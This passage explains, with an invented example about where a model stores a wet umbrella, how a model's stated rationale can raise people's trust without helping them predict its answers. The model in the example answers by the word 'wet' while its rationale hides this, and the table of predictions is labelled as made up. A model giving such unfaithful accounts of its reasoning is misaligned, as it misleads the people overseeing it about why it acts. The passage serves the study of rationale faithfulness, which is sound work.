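Lena's umbrella shows how a rationale can increase people's trust in a model without helping them predict its answers. Suppose the model picks the bathtub whenever a question contains the word "wet", and otherwise puts umbrellas and raincoats in the wardrobe. Its rationale says that wet umbrellas drip and bathtubs drain. This is true and convincing, but it doesn't disclose that the word "wet" determined the answer, much as rationales often don't mention a planted hint.

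A reader now predicts the model's answers to four altered questions (all the answers here are invented). She expects the model to answer "bathtub" every time if she hasn't seen the rationale, but after reading it, she expects that answer whenever something is dripping and the drain works.

| Altered question | Prediction without rationale | Prediction with rationale | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
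| Omar has a wet raincoat | bathtub | bathtub | bathtub |
| Lena's umbrella is "soaked" | bathtub | bathtub | wardrobe |
| The umbrella is wet, but the drain is blocked | bathtub | wardrobe | bathtub |
| The umbrella is dry | bathtub | wardrobe | wardrobe |

She gets two of four right with or without the rationale, which helps with the dry umbrella and misleads her about the blocked drain. But she now has a sensible reason for each prediction, so she will probably feel surer of her predictions and trust the model more. If the rationale had been that the model looks for the word "wet", she would have trusted the model less and predicted all four answers correctly.
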